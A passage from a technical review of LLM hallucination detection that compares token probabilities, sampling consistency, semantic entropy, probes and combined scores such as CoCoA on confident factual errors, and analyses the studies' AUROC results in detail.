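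One of its results also fits poorly with a single common cause. For each method, Chen and colleagues listed the 10% of QASC questions with the highest uncertainty. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity was 0.08 for semantic entropy and P(True), 0.13 for semantic entropy and the graph method, and 0.22 for the graph method and P(True). Two random lists would have a similarity of about 0.05. At 0.08, two lists share about 15% of their questions, compared with 10% by chance.

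If one underlying quantity largely determined all three scores, the lists should overlap far more than they do. But the comparison mixes right and wrong answers and covers the questions with the highest uncertainty. A shared blind spot would consist of errors with the lowest uncertainty, and the methods could still agree on those.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

The second premise requires that a model make some errors as confidently as it gives correct answers. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors on questions the model can answer correctly. They asked each question six times, once taking the most probable token at every step and five times sampling at temperature 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six answers were correct.

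They then asked the question again after an introduction that should not affect the answer. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students named Alice and Bob take a difficult test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The model now gave wrong answers to some questions it had previously answered correctly six times.

Simhi and colleagues tested models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated errors from correct answers in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the certain side.

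The follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more ordinary prompts, including requests to be accurate. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Across the prompt types, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave wrong answers to some questions they could otherwise answer correctly: 4% to 6% of those in TriviaQA and 7% to 14% of those in Natural Questions. Between 9% and 43% of the errors produced by the ordinary prompts were classed as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty.

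Six correct answers are only indirect evidence of knowledge, so *HACK* checked the classification by steering the models, adding the average difference between the activations of correct and wrong answers to their activations as they responded. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had failed six times. The certain errors recurred under different prompts more often than expected by chance. On Natural Questions, with certainty defined by semantic entropy, the sets of certain errors from two prompts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.13 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 for random sets of errors of the same size.

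Both papers tested ways to stop these errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* withheld answers with low certainty, measured by token probability, the entropy of the outputs or the diversity of repeated samples. All three measures missed a substantial share of the errors, and sample diversity did worst. In *HACK*, prompting the model to reflect on its answer caught the smallest share of high-certainty errors, followed by certainty-based methods. Linear probes caught more, and a probe trained with extra examples of high-certainty errors caught the most, although it still missed many.

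The certainty-based methods fail partly because the researchers used certainty to select the errors. The two papers still establish that a model can give a false answer with the certainty it usually has for true ones, which supports the second premise.

These errors also give a reason to doubt the conclusion, because each came from a model that had answered the same question correctly under another prompt. The model therefore contains information that points to the error, but the usual signals don't detect it. Comparing the model's answers across several prompts could expose the disagreement, even when ten samples from one prompt would all match.

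These errors are also a minority. The three base models in *HACK* failed all six attempts on about 30% of TriviaQA questions and on 60% to 64% of Natural Questions. If those failures count as errors, only about 4% to 10% of all errors occurred on questions the model could answer. The certainty tests left out the larger group of errors, which would include any false fact that the model learned and repeats under every prompt.

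### Post-training and confident errors

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted confident errors, which they defined as wrong answers with a geometric mean token probability of at least 0.95. They did not check whether the model knew the right answer. They compared five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training, the instruction and preference training that follows initial training on text. The models answered 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying popularity.

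| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Wrong share of confident answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

Post-training made confident errors 10 to 35 times as common. It also made confident correct answers 1.7 to 3.6 times as common, so the models became more confident in general. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, adjusts for this general increase and still shows a large change. But only 5% to 16% of the post-trained models' errors reached a token probability of 0.95, so a threshold at that level would flag the rest.

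Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were wrong answers, so faulty grading explains little of the result. The exact size of the increase is less certain because the paper's tables conflict. One lists 1,768 confident errors for the post-trained Qwen3-8B and another lists 924. The tables also differ on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy, but in all of them confident errors rose about tenfold or more.

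Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the model's weights, but their counts suggest that the chat format matters at least as much. Replacing the format with a bare question removed 49% of the increase for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. Confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. That comparison is imperfect because the base models also saw two worked examples that the bare prompt lacked.

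In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with public checkpoints, the number of confident errors rose at each stage of training. The base model made 63. Training on example responses raised the number to 258, training on preferences between pairs of responses raised it to 621, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised it to 852. Meanwhile, the average entropy of the first answer token fell from 3.63 to 1.94.

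For the preference stage, Huang and colleagues propose a mechanism. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is preferred. Its loss for each pair is:

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Here σ is the logistic function, β is a positive constant, and Δ measures how far training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which approaches zero as Δ grows but never reaches it. Training therefore keeps pushing the responses apart, however large the gap. The proof covers only the training pairs, so whether the effect carries over to new factual questions has to be tested experimentally.

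They tested this by capping the gap. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 2,409 confident errors with standard DPO and 1,559 with the cap. After one pass, it made 1,630 with standard DPO and 1,591 with the cap. The cap also made the remaining errors easier to detect. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, it raised the AUROC of sampling consistency from 0.508 to 0.658, that of average token probability from 0.564 to 0.714, and that of the entropy of the model's final output distribution from 0.615 to 0.781.

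This is the most direct evidence for a common cause, because one change to the training objective moved three signals in the same direction. But all three depend on the model's output probabilities, so the result isn't evidence about signals that don't depend on them.

### Repeated errors and what the probabilities still reveal

Huang and colleagues also drew ten new answers for each confident error at temperature 0.7, and 68.4% of the errors persisted. In a more detailed test, the share was 68.4% for Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B. At temperature 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy, it fell to 44.1% and 49.5%. More randomness rarely produced the right answer, which appeared at most 12.4% of the time.

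The paper gives semantic entropy an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones, but does not specify whether these figures cover all answers or only confident ones. The 0.51 more plausibly covers only confident answers. In a benchmark restricted to answers with a probability of at least 0.95, sampling consistency scored similarly, at 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. Semantic entropy did far better when Phillips and colleagues tested it on all the TriviaQA answers of a smaller model, Qwen3 4B. The drop to 0.51 is therefore not good evidence that semantic entropy fails on post-trained models in general.

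The benchmark on confident answers is more informative about overlap because it supplies the reverse of Tan and colleagues' test. Tan and colleagues selected errors that were consistent across samples and found that token probability did close to chance on them. Huang and colleagues selected answers with high token probability and found that sampling consistency did little better than chance. Each signal does badly on the errors that the other misses, which is good evidence that the two signals share a blind spot for short factual questions and models of this size.

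The output probabilities still carried some information. The entropy of the final layer's distribution had an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B on the same confident answers. Entropy depends on the probability of every token in the vocabulary, including the unlikely ones.

Two answers can have the same top-token probability but different entropy. If the top token has a probability of 0.95 and one alternative has the remaining 0.05, the entropy is 0.20 nats. If 50 alternatives share the remaining 0.05 equally, the entropy is 0.39 nats.

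The practical gain was modest. Withholding the 20% of confident answers with the highest entropy raised the accuracy of the remaining confident answers to 77.7% for Mistral-7B, from 74.6% for the full set, and to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 73.8%. This removed about 30% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 37% of Qwen3-8B's, whereas withholding the same number of answers at random would remove 20% on average.

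Other defences faced a similar trade-off. Huang and colleagues tested several methods, including repeated sampling, a second turn in which the model reviewed its answer, and a prompt that invited it to answer "I do not know". None removed more than 8.3% of confident errors while keeping at least 97% of confident correct answers. On Qwen3-8B, the "I do not know" prompt removed 75% of the confident errors but also 35% of the correct answers. On Mistral-7B, it removed only 8% of the errors.

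### Reading the layers through the vocabulary

To find where confident errors arise inside the model, Huang and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens. A model normally turns only its last layer's activations into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same final step to the activations h at an earlier layer l:

p(l) = softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

The function norm rescales the activations, the matrix W converts them into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities roughly indicate which token the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

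In the post-trained 32-layer Mistral-7B, the choice of token stabilized at layer 27.3 on average for confident correct answers and at layer 28.4 for confident errors. The gap between the two highest-scoring tokens stayed near zero through most of the network, then rose above 4 points in the last few layers. The curves for right and wrong answers largely overlapped. Huang and colleagues conclude that the activations give "no early warning signal" of a confident error.

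That conclusion is too strong for the method. Both groups contained only answers that ended with a probability of at least 0.95, so the top token's lead over the next one had to become large by the last layer in both. The analysis also reduces thousands of activation values to a few summaries, such as the top token and its lead. A trained probe can weight each value separately and find a difference that doesn't affect those summaries. Middle layers may also hold information in a form that the output matrix cannot decode. Trained probes elsewhere in the same paper did separate confident errors from confident correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82.

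The logit-lens results further support the second premise by showing that right and wrong answers can reach high confidence by similar routes. The activations may still differ in ways that matter.

### Recall and truth

Cheang and colleagues provide a better test of the first premise for activations. They trained probes and compared them with output-level signals on two kinds of error. They had the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 statements about people, each missing the name of the person's father, mother or spouse, or their date of birth.

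For every wrong answer, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name, so that information about the name could not reach the point where the model writes its answer. They measured how much this changed the output probabilities. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, meaning that it depended on something the model had learned about the person. Otherwise they called it unassociated. They classified 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's as associated.

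Earlier research described a model recalling a fact in three steps. Its early layers build up information about the subject, its middle layers carry that information to the end of the prompt, and its upper layers extract the answer. When Cheang and colleagues disrupted each step in turn, associated errors changed much as correct answers did, while unassociated errors changed less. The labelling rule guarantees part of this result, because it also relies on blocking attention. Disrupting the activations directly, at the subject's name and at the last token, produced the same pattern, and this evidence is more independent of the rule.

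The activations at the end of the prompt divided the same way. By layer 25 of Llama, those for unassociated errors were still fairly similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, while those for correct answers and associated errors had spread out, to about 0.2 within each group. This is plausibly because the model uses little information about the particular person when it makes an unassociated error, so the shared wording of the prompt dominates the activations. The activations therefore seem to track whether the model is recalling something about the person, which can produce a true or a false answer.

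Cheang and colleagues then measured how well each signal separates the two kinds of error from correct answers. They trained a separate set of probes for each kind. These are the AUROC values:

| Signal | Associated, Llama | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Llama | Unassociated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Sampling consistency, five samples | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
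| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Every signal works well on unassociated errors and much less well on associated ones, as the common-cause argument predicts. Of all these studies, this one supports the argument best, because it covers activations as well as outputs and does not select errors by any of the signals it tests. However, its selection rule favours unusually strong associations, because an error counts as associated only if it depends on the person's name more than the average correct answer does. This may be why token probability falls slightly below 0.5.

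A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to answer those it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, which is close to its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it to refuse questions with associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

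The premise does not hold completely, however. If activations reflected only the strength of the association, the probe on the last token should score about 0.5 on associated errors, but it scored 0.69 on Llama (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72). That probe used only the last layer, and Azaria and Mitchell had found a middle layer more informative in OPT-6.7b. Cheang and colleagues also report that associated errors and correct answers do not form separate clusters, but this is a weak test. Clustering measures use distances over all the activation values, so a probe could detect a difference along one direction even if that difference barely affected the clustering measures.

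The experiment reports each signal's performance separately, so it does not show whether the probes and the repeated samples miss the same associated errors. It did not test stated confidence. None of these studies shows every signal failing on every confident error, although output-level signals can all fail together on some questions that have no answer.

Associated errors and the confident errors of post-trained models also may not be the same phenomenon. Cheang and colleagues found that associated errors made up 14% of answers about the people with the most Wikipedia page views, but 1% of answers about those with the fewest. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were most common for less popular subjects, with between 10 and 10,000 page views a month. Post-training may therefore raise the probability of weakly associated answers. In the base models, probes detected weakly associated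 errors well. If activations still distinguish these errors from correct answers after post-training, a probe could catch some confident errors that token probabilities and repeated samples no longer reveal.

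## The case that token probabilities and repeated sampling miss different errors

Token probabilities and repeated samples come from the same output distribution, but a token-probability signal scores the wording of one answer, while sampling consistency compares the meanings of several. An answer can therefore look safe on one measure and risky on the other. If this often happens with wrong answers, each signal will catch errors that the other misses.

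### How the two signals can come apart

A model can give the same answer in every sample even when each wording of that answer has a low probability. Suppose a model always answers that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, but has 20 equally likely ways of wording this. Each wording has a probability of 0.05, but if we draw ten samples, they all mean the same thing. *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model assigning inconsistent probabilities to answers that mean the same thing.

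A probability that is low only because it is split among many wordings doesn't help detect errors, since a correct answer with 20 wordings would score just as low. Token probabilities add information to repeated sampling only if errors that recur across samples tend to have lower probabilities than correct answers that recur. One reason to expect this is that a few samples can agree by chance even when the model gives other answers some probability. The samples then look the same as if the model gave almost all its probability to one answer, but the token probabilities can show the difference.

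An answer can also have a high probability score and still change between samples, depending on how the score is calculated. At temperature 1, an answer with a whole-sequence probability of 0.9 appears in nine samples out of ten on average, so it cannot change much. A per-token average, however, can be high even when one token is uncertain. In the twelve-token answer about Sotorasib, for example, the geometric mean was 0.93, but the last letter of the mutation had a probability of only 0.60, so repeated samples would often name a different mutation.

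Whether these possibilities help in practice depends on the task. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) note that token confidence can in principle catch errors that the model repeats consistently across samples, which leave semantic entropy at zero. But on synthetic arithmetic problems, token confidence fell below chance in four independent measurements. Semantic entropy seemed to work well on the same problems, but a rule that uses only the number of digits and operations in the question did almost exactly as well. Signals that only track difficulty cannot separate a wrong answer from a right answer to an equally hard question, and combining them would not change that.

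### The four cells of the DECK taxonomy

Chauhan uses the two measures to sort errors into a taxonomy called DECK. One threshold separates high from low agreement between samples, and another separates high from low token confidence. The four resulting categories are Drift, Entrenched, Confabulation and Knotted.

In the examples below, a hypothetical model doesn't know the occupation of an obscure botanist. The answer "politician" comes from Chauhan, who suggests that models sometimes fall back on the most common answer to a question of this form. The other details are invented.

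| Cell | Samples | Token confidence | Example | Signals expected to flag it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Differ | High | Fluent sentences call the botanist a lawyer, a painter and an engineer, and nearly every token is probable | Sampling, judge model |
| Entrenched | Agree | High | Every sample says "politician", with high probability | Independent judge model only |
| Confabulation | Differ | Low | The occupation changes each time and always has a low probability | All three |
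| Knotted | Agree | Low | Every sample says "politician", with low probability | Token probability, judge model |

Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" for all wrong answers that change arbitrarily between samples. In DECK, the word covers only those with low token confidence, and the rest fall under Drift.

The common-cause argument predicts that strongly associated errors will be Entrenched. DECK is compatible with that prediction, but adds that many other errors fall in Drift or Knotted, where one output-level signal can detect errors that the other misses. How far the two disagree therefore depends on how many errors fall in each cell.

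### How often the signals disagreed

Chauhan tested Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 500 questions from each of four datasets. The datasets were TriviaQA, PopQA, the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, and HaluEval, whose questions are meant to provoke false answers.

The experiment used 15 scorers. Six measured consistency across five samples at temperature 1, five used token probabilities, and four were judge models. For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, Chauhan kept the scorer with the highest AUROC from each of these three groups. Chauhan set each scorer's threshold to maximise the share of errors it flagged minus the share of correct answers it flagged.

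The sampling and token-based scorers disagreed on 21% to 42% of the errors. All of these disagreements fell in Drift or Knotted because the definitions place errors that only the sampling scorer flags in Drift and errors that only the token-based scorer flags in Knotted. Chauhan therefore treats where the disagreements fell as a check of internal consistency, not as evidence for the taxonomy.

The measured disagreement needs two qualifications. In seven of the 12 combinations, the best token-based scorer was P(True), which measures the model's verdict on its answer rather than the answer's probability. Some of the disagreement also looks like noise. The highest figure, 42%, comes from Gemini on HaluEval, where the sampling scorer had an AUROC of 0.571 and the token-based scorer 0.530. Both are so close to chance that they would disagree often even if they didn't detect different kinds of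 error.

Chauhan reports enough counts for one combination, Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, to work out the joint miss rate. The sampling scorer measured how far the samples avoided contradicting one another, and the token-based scorer was P(True). The model made 205 errors:

| | P(True) misses | P(True) flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling misses | 35 | 28 | 63 |
| Sampling flags | 23 | 119 | 142 |
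| Total | 58 | 147 | 205 |

Both scorers missed the same 17% of the errors, about twice the 9% expected if their misses were independent. The phi coefficient between their misses is 0.40. But each scorer also caught a good share of the errors that the other missed. P(True) caught 28 of the 63 that sampling missed, and sampling caught 23 of the 58 that P(True) missed.

Flagging an answer when either scorer does would catch 83% of the errors, compared with 69% for sampling alone, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate from 20% to 32%. Sampling alone could catch about 78% of the errors at that higher false-alarm rate, based on its AUROC of 0.810 and the assumption that its scores are normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers. By this rough estimate, the second scorer adds about five percentage points to the share of errors caught.

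### What the judge models and external labels add

The judge models are a better test of the taxonomy because the cells are defined without their scores. If the taxonomy is right, a judge should flag many of the errors in the cells where an output-level signal fails.

For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, the sampling scorer and the best judge, GPT-4o, disagreed on 29% of the errors. Of these disagreements, 49% fell in the Knotted cell and 23% in the Entrenched cell. The sampling scorer rates everything in those cells as safe, so the judge caught errors there that sampling missed, about 21% of all the errors in that condition.

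The result differs for GPT-4o's own answers on PopQA. Sampling and the best judge, Llama-3-8B, disagreed on 52% of the errors, and 70% of these disagreements fell in Confabulation. The sampling scorer flags every error in Confabulation by definition, so the judge must have missed the errors there on which they disagreed. Sampling therefore caught at least 36% of all errors in this condition that the judge missed. Chauhan, however, presents this as a case where the judge helps and sampling cannot.

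The judge test supports the claim that different signals catch different errors, but it does not show that a judge reliably catches the errors the other signals miss. The result also depends on how often the judge flags answers. Even a judge that flagged answers at random would disagree with sampling in all four cells.

Chauhan also used labels that come from the questions. Unanswerable questions and questions about popular subjects should lead to Entrenched answers, questions about rare subjects to Confabulation, and HaluEval's questions to Entrenched or Knotted answers. These are the shares of answers in the predicted cells:

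| Questions | Predicted cell | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Entrenched | 62% | 72% | 71% |
| HaluEval | Entrenched or Knotted | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Popular subjects | Entrenched | 87% | 67% | 53% |
| Rare subjects | Confabulation | 50% | 38% | 38% |

The shares are weak evidence about errors because they also include correct answers. A correct answer that a model repeats with high probability is counted in the same cell as an Entrenched error. Models usually know more about popular subjects, so many of the answers in the third row may be correct. That row is also based on only 45 questions per model, and only Llama-3-8B's answers there differed clearly from its answers about moderately popular subjects.

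The row for rare subjects (115 questions) fits the theory better. Confabulation was the most common cell for all three models, although Entrenched answers made up about 30% for GPT-4o and Gemini. Fitting the thresholds on separate questions changed the most common cell in only one of the table's 12 results, but it moved some shares by up to 12 percentage points.

Grading may also inflate the Entrenched cell. For three of the datasets, Chauhan counts an answer as right only if it contains a reference answer, ignoring differences such as capitals and punctuation. A right answer in another form would therefore count as an Entrenched error if the model repeated it confidently.

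### Repeated errors in newer models

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) from the bank BNY tested newer and larger models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Their seven datasets included general questions, financial and legal knowledge, summaries of financial texts and images of handwritten cheques. They usually drew ten answers per question at temperature 1.

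They first counted the errors for which every sampled answer fell into one meaning group, so that semantic entropy was zero. The share ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on the financial summaries. They then measured token uncertainty within this group using a score called TopK:

U = (1/N) × Σ Hᵢ + Var(ℓᵢ)

For each of the N samples, Hᵢ is the average entropy over the few most probable tokens at each position, and ℓᵢ is the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. The second term is the variance of ℓᵢ across the samples, so TopK uses variation between samples as well as token probabilities.

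On six of the seven datasets, the median TopK score was higher for errors than for correct answers, even though semantic entropy was zero for both. This is the best evidence that token probabilities can reveal errors that semantic entropy misses. The exception was SQuAD, where models answer questions about a supplied passage.

The TopK scores of errors and correct answers still overlapped a lot. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the errors in the group scored lower than the median correct answer. A threshold at that median would miss those errors and flag half of the group's correct answers. An uninformative score would put about 50% of errors below the median, so TopK ranged from useful on some datasets to no better than chance on others.

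The 99% figure is also weaker evidence about the models than it seems. Pawar and colleagues compared answers by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and grouped those whose similarity reached a threshold between 0.80 and 0.95, chosen separately for each dataset. Two summaries of the same document could easily reach such a threshold even if they disagreed about a number or a date.

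Another measure in the same experiments used the similarities directly, without forming groups. For GPT-5.4, it had an AUROC of 0.750 on the financial summaries and 0.774 on the cheques, compared with 0.492 and 0.500 for standard semantic entropy. The samples therefore contained information about these errors that the grouping step discarded. The same measure scored 0.468 and 0.581 for GPT-4.1-mini, so comparing samples better does not always help.

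### Multiplying confidence and consistency

If token probabilities and repeated sampling miss different errors, combining them should improve detection. The full version of semantic entropy already combines them by weighting each meaning by the probabilities of the answers that express it. But *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a normalising step that divides each answer's probability by the total for all the samples. When every sample has the same meaning, that meaning therefore gets a probability of 1 and the entropy is zero, however improbable the individual answers were.

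CoCoA, the method of Vashurin and colleagues, keeps that information by multiplying token uncertainty by disagreement between samples:

U(y) = u(y) × (1/M) × Σ (1 − s(y, yᵢ))

Here u(y) is the token uncertainty of the answer y, for example 1 minus its probability. The function s gives the similarity, from 0 to 1, between y and each of M sampled alternatives. The formula comes from minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss. In the usual version, the loss is the dissimilarity between the chosen answer and other answers the model might give. CoCoA multiplies that loss by the model's uncertainty about the chosen answer.

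A product is high only when both factors are high. Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest taking the maximum of the two uncertainties as a more cautious rule for high-risk uses. The difference is clear with illustrative values for the four DECK cells:

| Cell | Token uncertainty | Disagreement | Product | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Drift | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
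| Knotted | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Entrenched | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

CoCoA's product of the two uncertainties gives low scores to Drift and Knotted errors, each of which only one signal detects. If all the samples meant the same thing, the product would be zero regardless of the token probability. CoCoA can still improve the ranking by reducing false alarms, since it also lowers the scores of correct answers that only one signal flags. Taking the maximum of the two uncertainties catches both kinds of error but raises more false alarms, and it requires the uncertainties to be on comparable scales.

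Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Falcon families. They measured how much each signal improved average answer quality when the system rejected up to half of its answers. On this scale, random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1.

| Task and model | Sequence probability | Consistency | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
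| Question answering, Llama | 0.409 | 0.437 | 0.451 |
| Question answering, Mistral | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.509 |
| Question answering, Falcon | 0.475 | 0.494 | 0.511 |
| Translation, Llama | 0.399 | 0.421 | 0.519 |
| Translation, Mistral | 0.383 | 0.392 | 0.497 |
| Translation, Falcon | 0.356 | 0.416 | 0.505 |

CoCoA beat both of its components every time. Its lead over the better component was only 0.014 to 0.034 on question answering, but 0.089 to 0.105 on translation, where one meaning has many acceptable wordings and the probability of any single wording is less informative. Post-training makes confident errors more common, so gains on base models may not carry over to the assistants people use.

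Adding the negative log-probability and the disagreement score worked less well than multiplying them. Vashurin and colleagues take this as evidence that the interaction between the two matters. Scale may also matter, because a negative log-probability can be much larger than 1 and outweigh a disagreement score that cannot exceed 1. Multiplication avoids this problem because rescaling either factor doesn't change how the product ranks answers.

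Hobelsberger and colleagues tested CoCoA independently on a post-trained Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. CoCoA had a slightly higher AUROC than sequence probability on yes-or-no questions (0.687 against 0.673) and on SQuAD (0.844 against 0.836). The two tied at 0.841 on TriviaQA. On grade-school mathematics, CoCoA scored lower (0.786 against 0.838). With 310 to 500 questions per dataset, the small gains could be due to chance. In this test, drawing ten extra samples per question improved ranking little or not at all, although CoCoA's scores were better calibrated on three of the four datasets.

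### Gated and stacked combinations

Pawar and colleagues designed two combinations that learn from labelled errors. Their gated method uses semantic entropy when the samples form two or more groups, and a logistic regression on features of the token probabilities when they form only one. Semantic entropy can't detect errors when there is only one group, so the switch lets the gated method, unlike CoCoA, give a Knotted error a high score.

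However, the rule puts two different quantities on one scale. If nine samples agree and one differs, standard semantic entropy is 0.33. If all ten agree and the classifier gives a 40% chance of error, the score is 0.40. The rule then ranks the unanimous answer as riskier, even though an entropy of 0.33 is not equivalent to a 33% chance of error.

The stacked method avoids this problem by using all the features for every question. It takes the token features of the samples, the number of meaning groups and other measures of disagreement, compresses them to at most 15 values, and fits one logistic regression to them. It can learn how much weight to give each kind of evidence if it has enough labelled examples from the same task.

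The table shows AUROC values for five text datasets, each with 171 to 200 questions. Each cell lists the value for GPT-5.1 first and GPT-5.4 second. HotpotQA requires the model to combine facts from several documents.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.523 / 0.503 | 0.767 / 0.725 | 0.608 / 0.584 | 0.653 / 0.611 | 0.799 / 0.698 |
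| AmbigQA | 0.706 / 0.628 | 0.682 / 0.633 | 0.740 / 0.676 | 0.696 / 0.651 | 0.665 / 0.601 |
| HotpotQA | 0.579 / 0.624 | 0.706 / 0.703 | 0.706 / 0.680 | 0.692 / 0.684 | 0.685 / 0.702 |
| SQuAD | 0.562 / 0.481 | 0.583 / 0.736 | 0.681 / 0.623 | 0.681 / 0.605 | 0.735 / 0.588 |
| Financial summaries | 0.500 / 0.492 | 0.440 / 0.562 | 0.521 / 0.679 | 0.481 / 0.388 | 0.483 / 0.496 |

Combining the signals usually beat standard semantic entropy but often failed to beat TopK. No combination was always best, and a method's score could change greatly between two models from the same company. On SQuAD, for example, the stacked method's score fell from 0.735 with one model to 0.588 with the other, while TopK's rose from 0.583 to 0.736.

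Part of this change may come from the model interface, because GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate token at each position, which makes the entropy term in TopK zero. TopK then measured only how much the average log-probability varied between samples. When Pawar and colleagues cut the candidates from three to one in GPT-4.1-mini's saved answers to the finance and law questions, TopK's AUROC fell from 0.721 to 0.621.

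A stacked method led or tied for the lead in 11 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, a gated method in three and a measure based only on meaning in one. The stacked family was within 0.05 of the leader in 20 of the 26. But the comparison used the best of three stacked variants, while TopK had only one version. In the main GPT-4.1-mini results, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped at least one competitor's on every dataset.

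A gain from the stacked method does not always mean that token probabilities and sampling complement each other. For GPT-4.1-mini on SQuAD, the stacked method scored about 0.76, while TopK and semantic entropy each scored about 0.45. But its strongest feature was response length, which may reflect the dataset's format. On AmbigQA, the stacked variants scored 0.53 to 0.56 for the same model, below the 0.63 of standard semantic entropy. With fewer than 200 labelled questions, a classifier can learn weights that do worse than a single signal.

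### Questions with no answer

Chauhan reports that all the output-level signals can fail together. When GPT-4o answered the unanswerable SelfAware questions, 13 of the 15 scorers had an AUROC below 0.5. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.331, compared with 0.675 on TriviaQA. For Llama-3-8B, nine scorers were below 0.5, and the best reached only 0.587. Combining scorers did not solve the problem, as every combination Chauhan tried scored between 0.41 and 0.61.

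Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot of output-level signals and suggests that it occurs because the model confidently repeats what it made up, and a judge model may have the same gap in its knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment gives it only limited support.

The grader counts a reply as right if it contains a phrase such as "I don't know" or "impossible to determine", and as a fabrication otherwise. It therefore counts a reply that sensibly rejects the question's premise as a fabrication if the reply doesn't use one of these phrases. GPT-4o gave only 47 replies that the grader accepted, so its AUROC values are imprecise. Of its 13 values below 0.5, only four have 95% confidence intervals entirely below 0.5.

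The comparison is also unusual because every "correct" answer is an expression of doubt. An AUROC below 0.5 means that expressions of doubt tend to get higher risk scores than fabrications, which is natural for a signal designed to detect doubt. These AUROC values do not measure how well the signal separates fabrications from correct answers to ordinary questions, which an overseer would need more often.

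The evidence that GPT-4o and Gemini repeated their fabrications is weaker still. For both models, the sampling scorer with the highest AUROC was exact match, at 0.499, and it returned zero for virtually every question. The threshold rule still classed all these answers as highly consistent. The percentages of answers in the Entrenched cell, 72% and 71%, therefore depend only on token confidence, as do the 29% and 30% disagreement rates between the sampling and token-based scorers. Llama-3-8B had a working sampling scorer, and 62% of its answers were in Entrenched and 27% in Drift.

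Chauhan then tested whether Llama-3-8B's activations contained an error signal that was missing from its outputs. A logistic regression trained on the final layer to predict correctness on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.72 on other TriviaQA questions but only 0.44 on SelfAware. This test used a compressed version of the model, but repeating it at higher numerical precision gave 0.43 on SelfAware, so compression did not cause the failure.

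Probes on other layers gave mixed results:

| Layer (of 32) | AUROC on SelfAware | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.54–0.72 |
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.38–0.57 |
| 24 | 0.61 | 0.51–0.71 |
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.33–0.52 |
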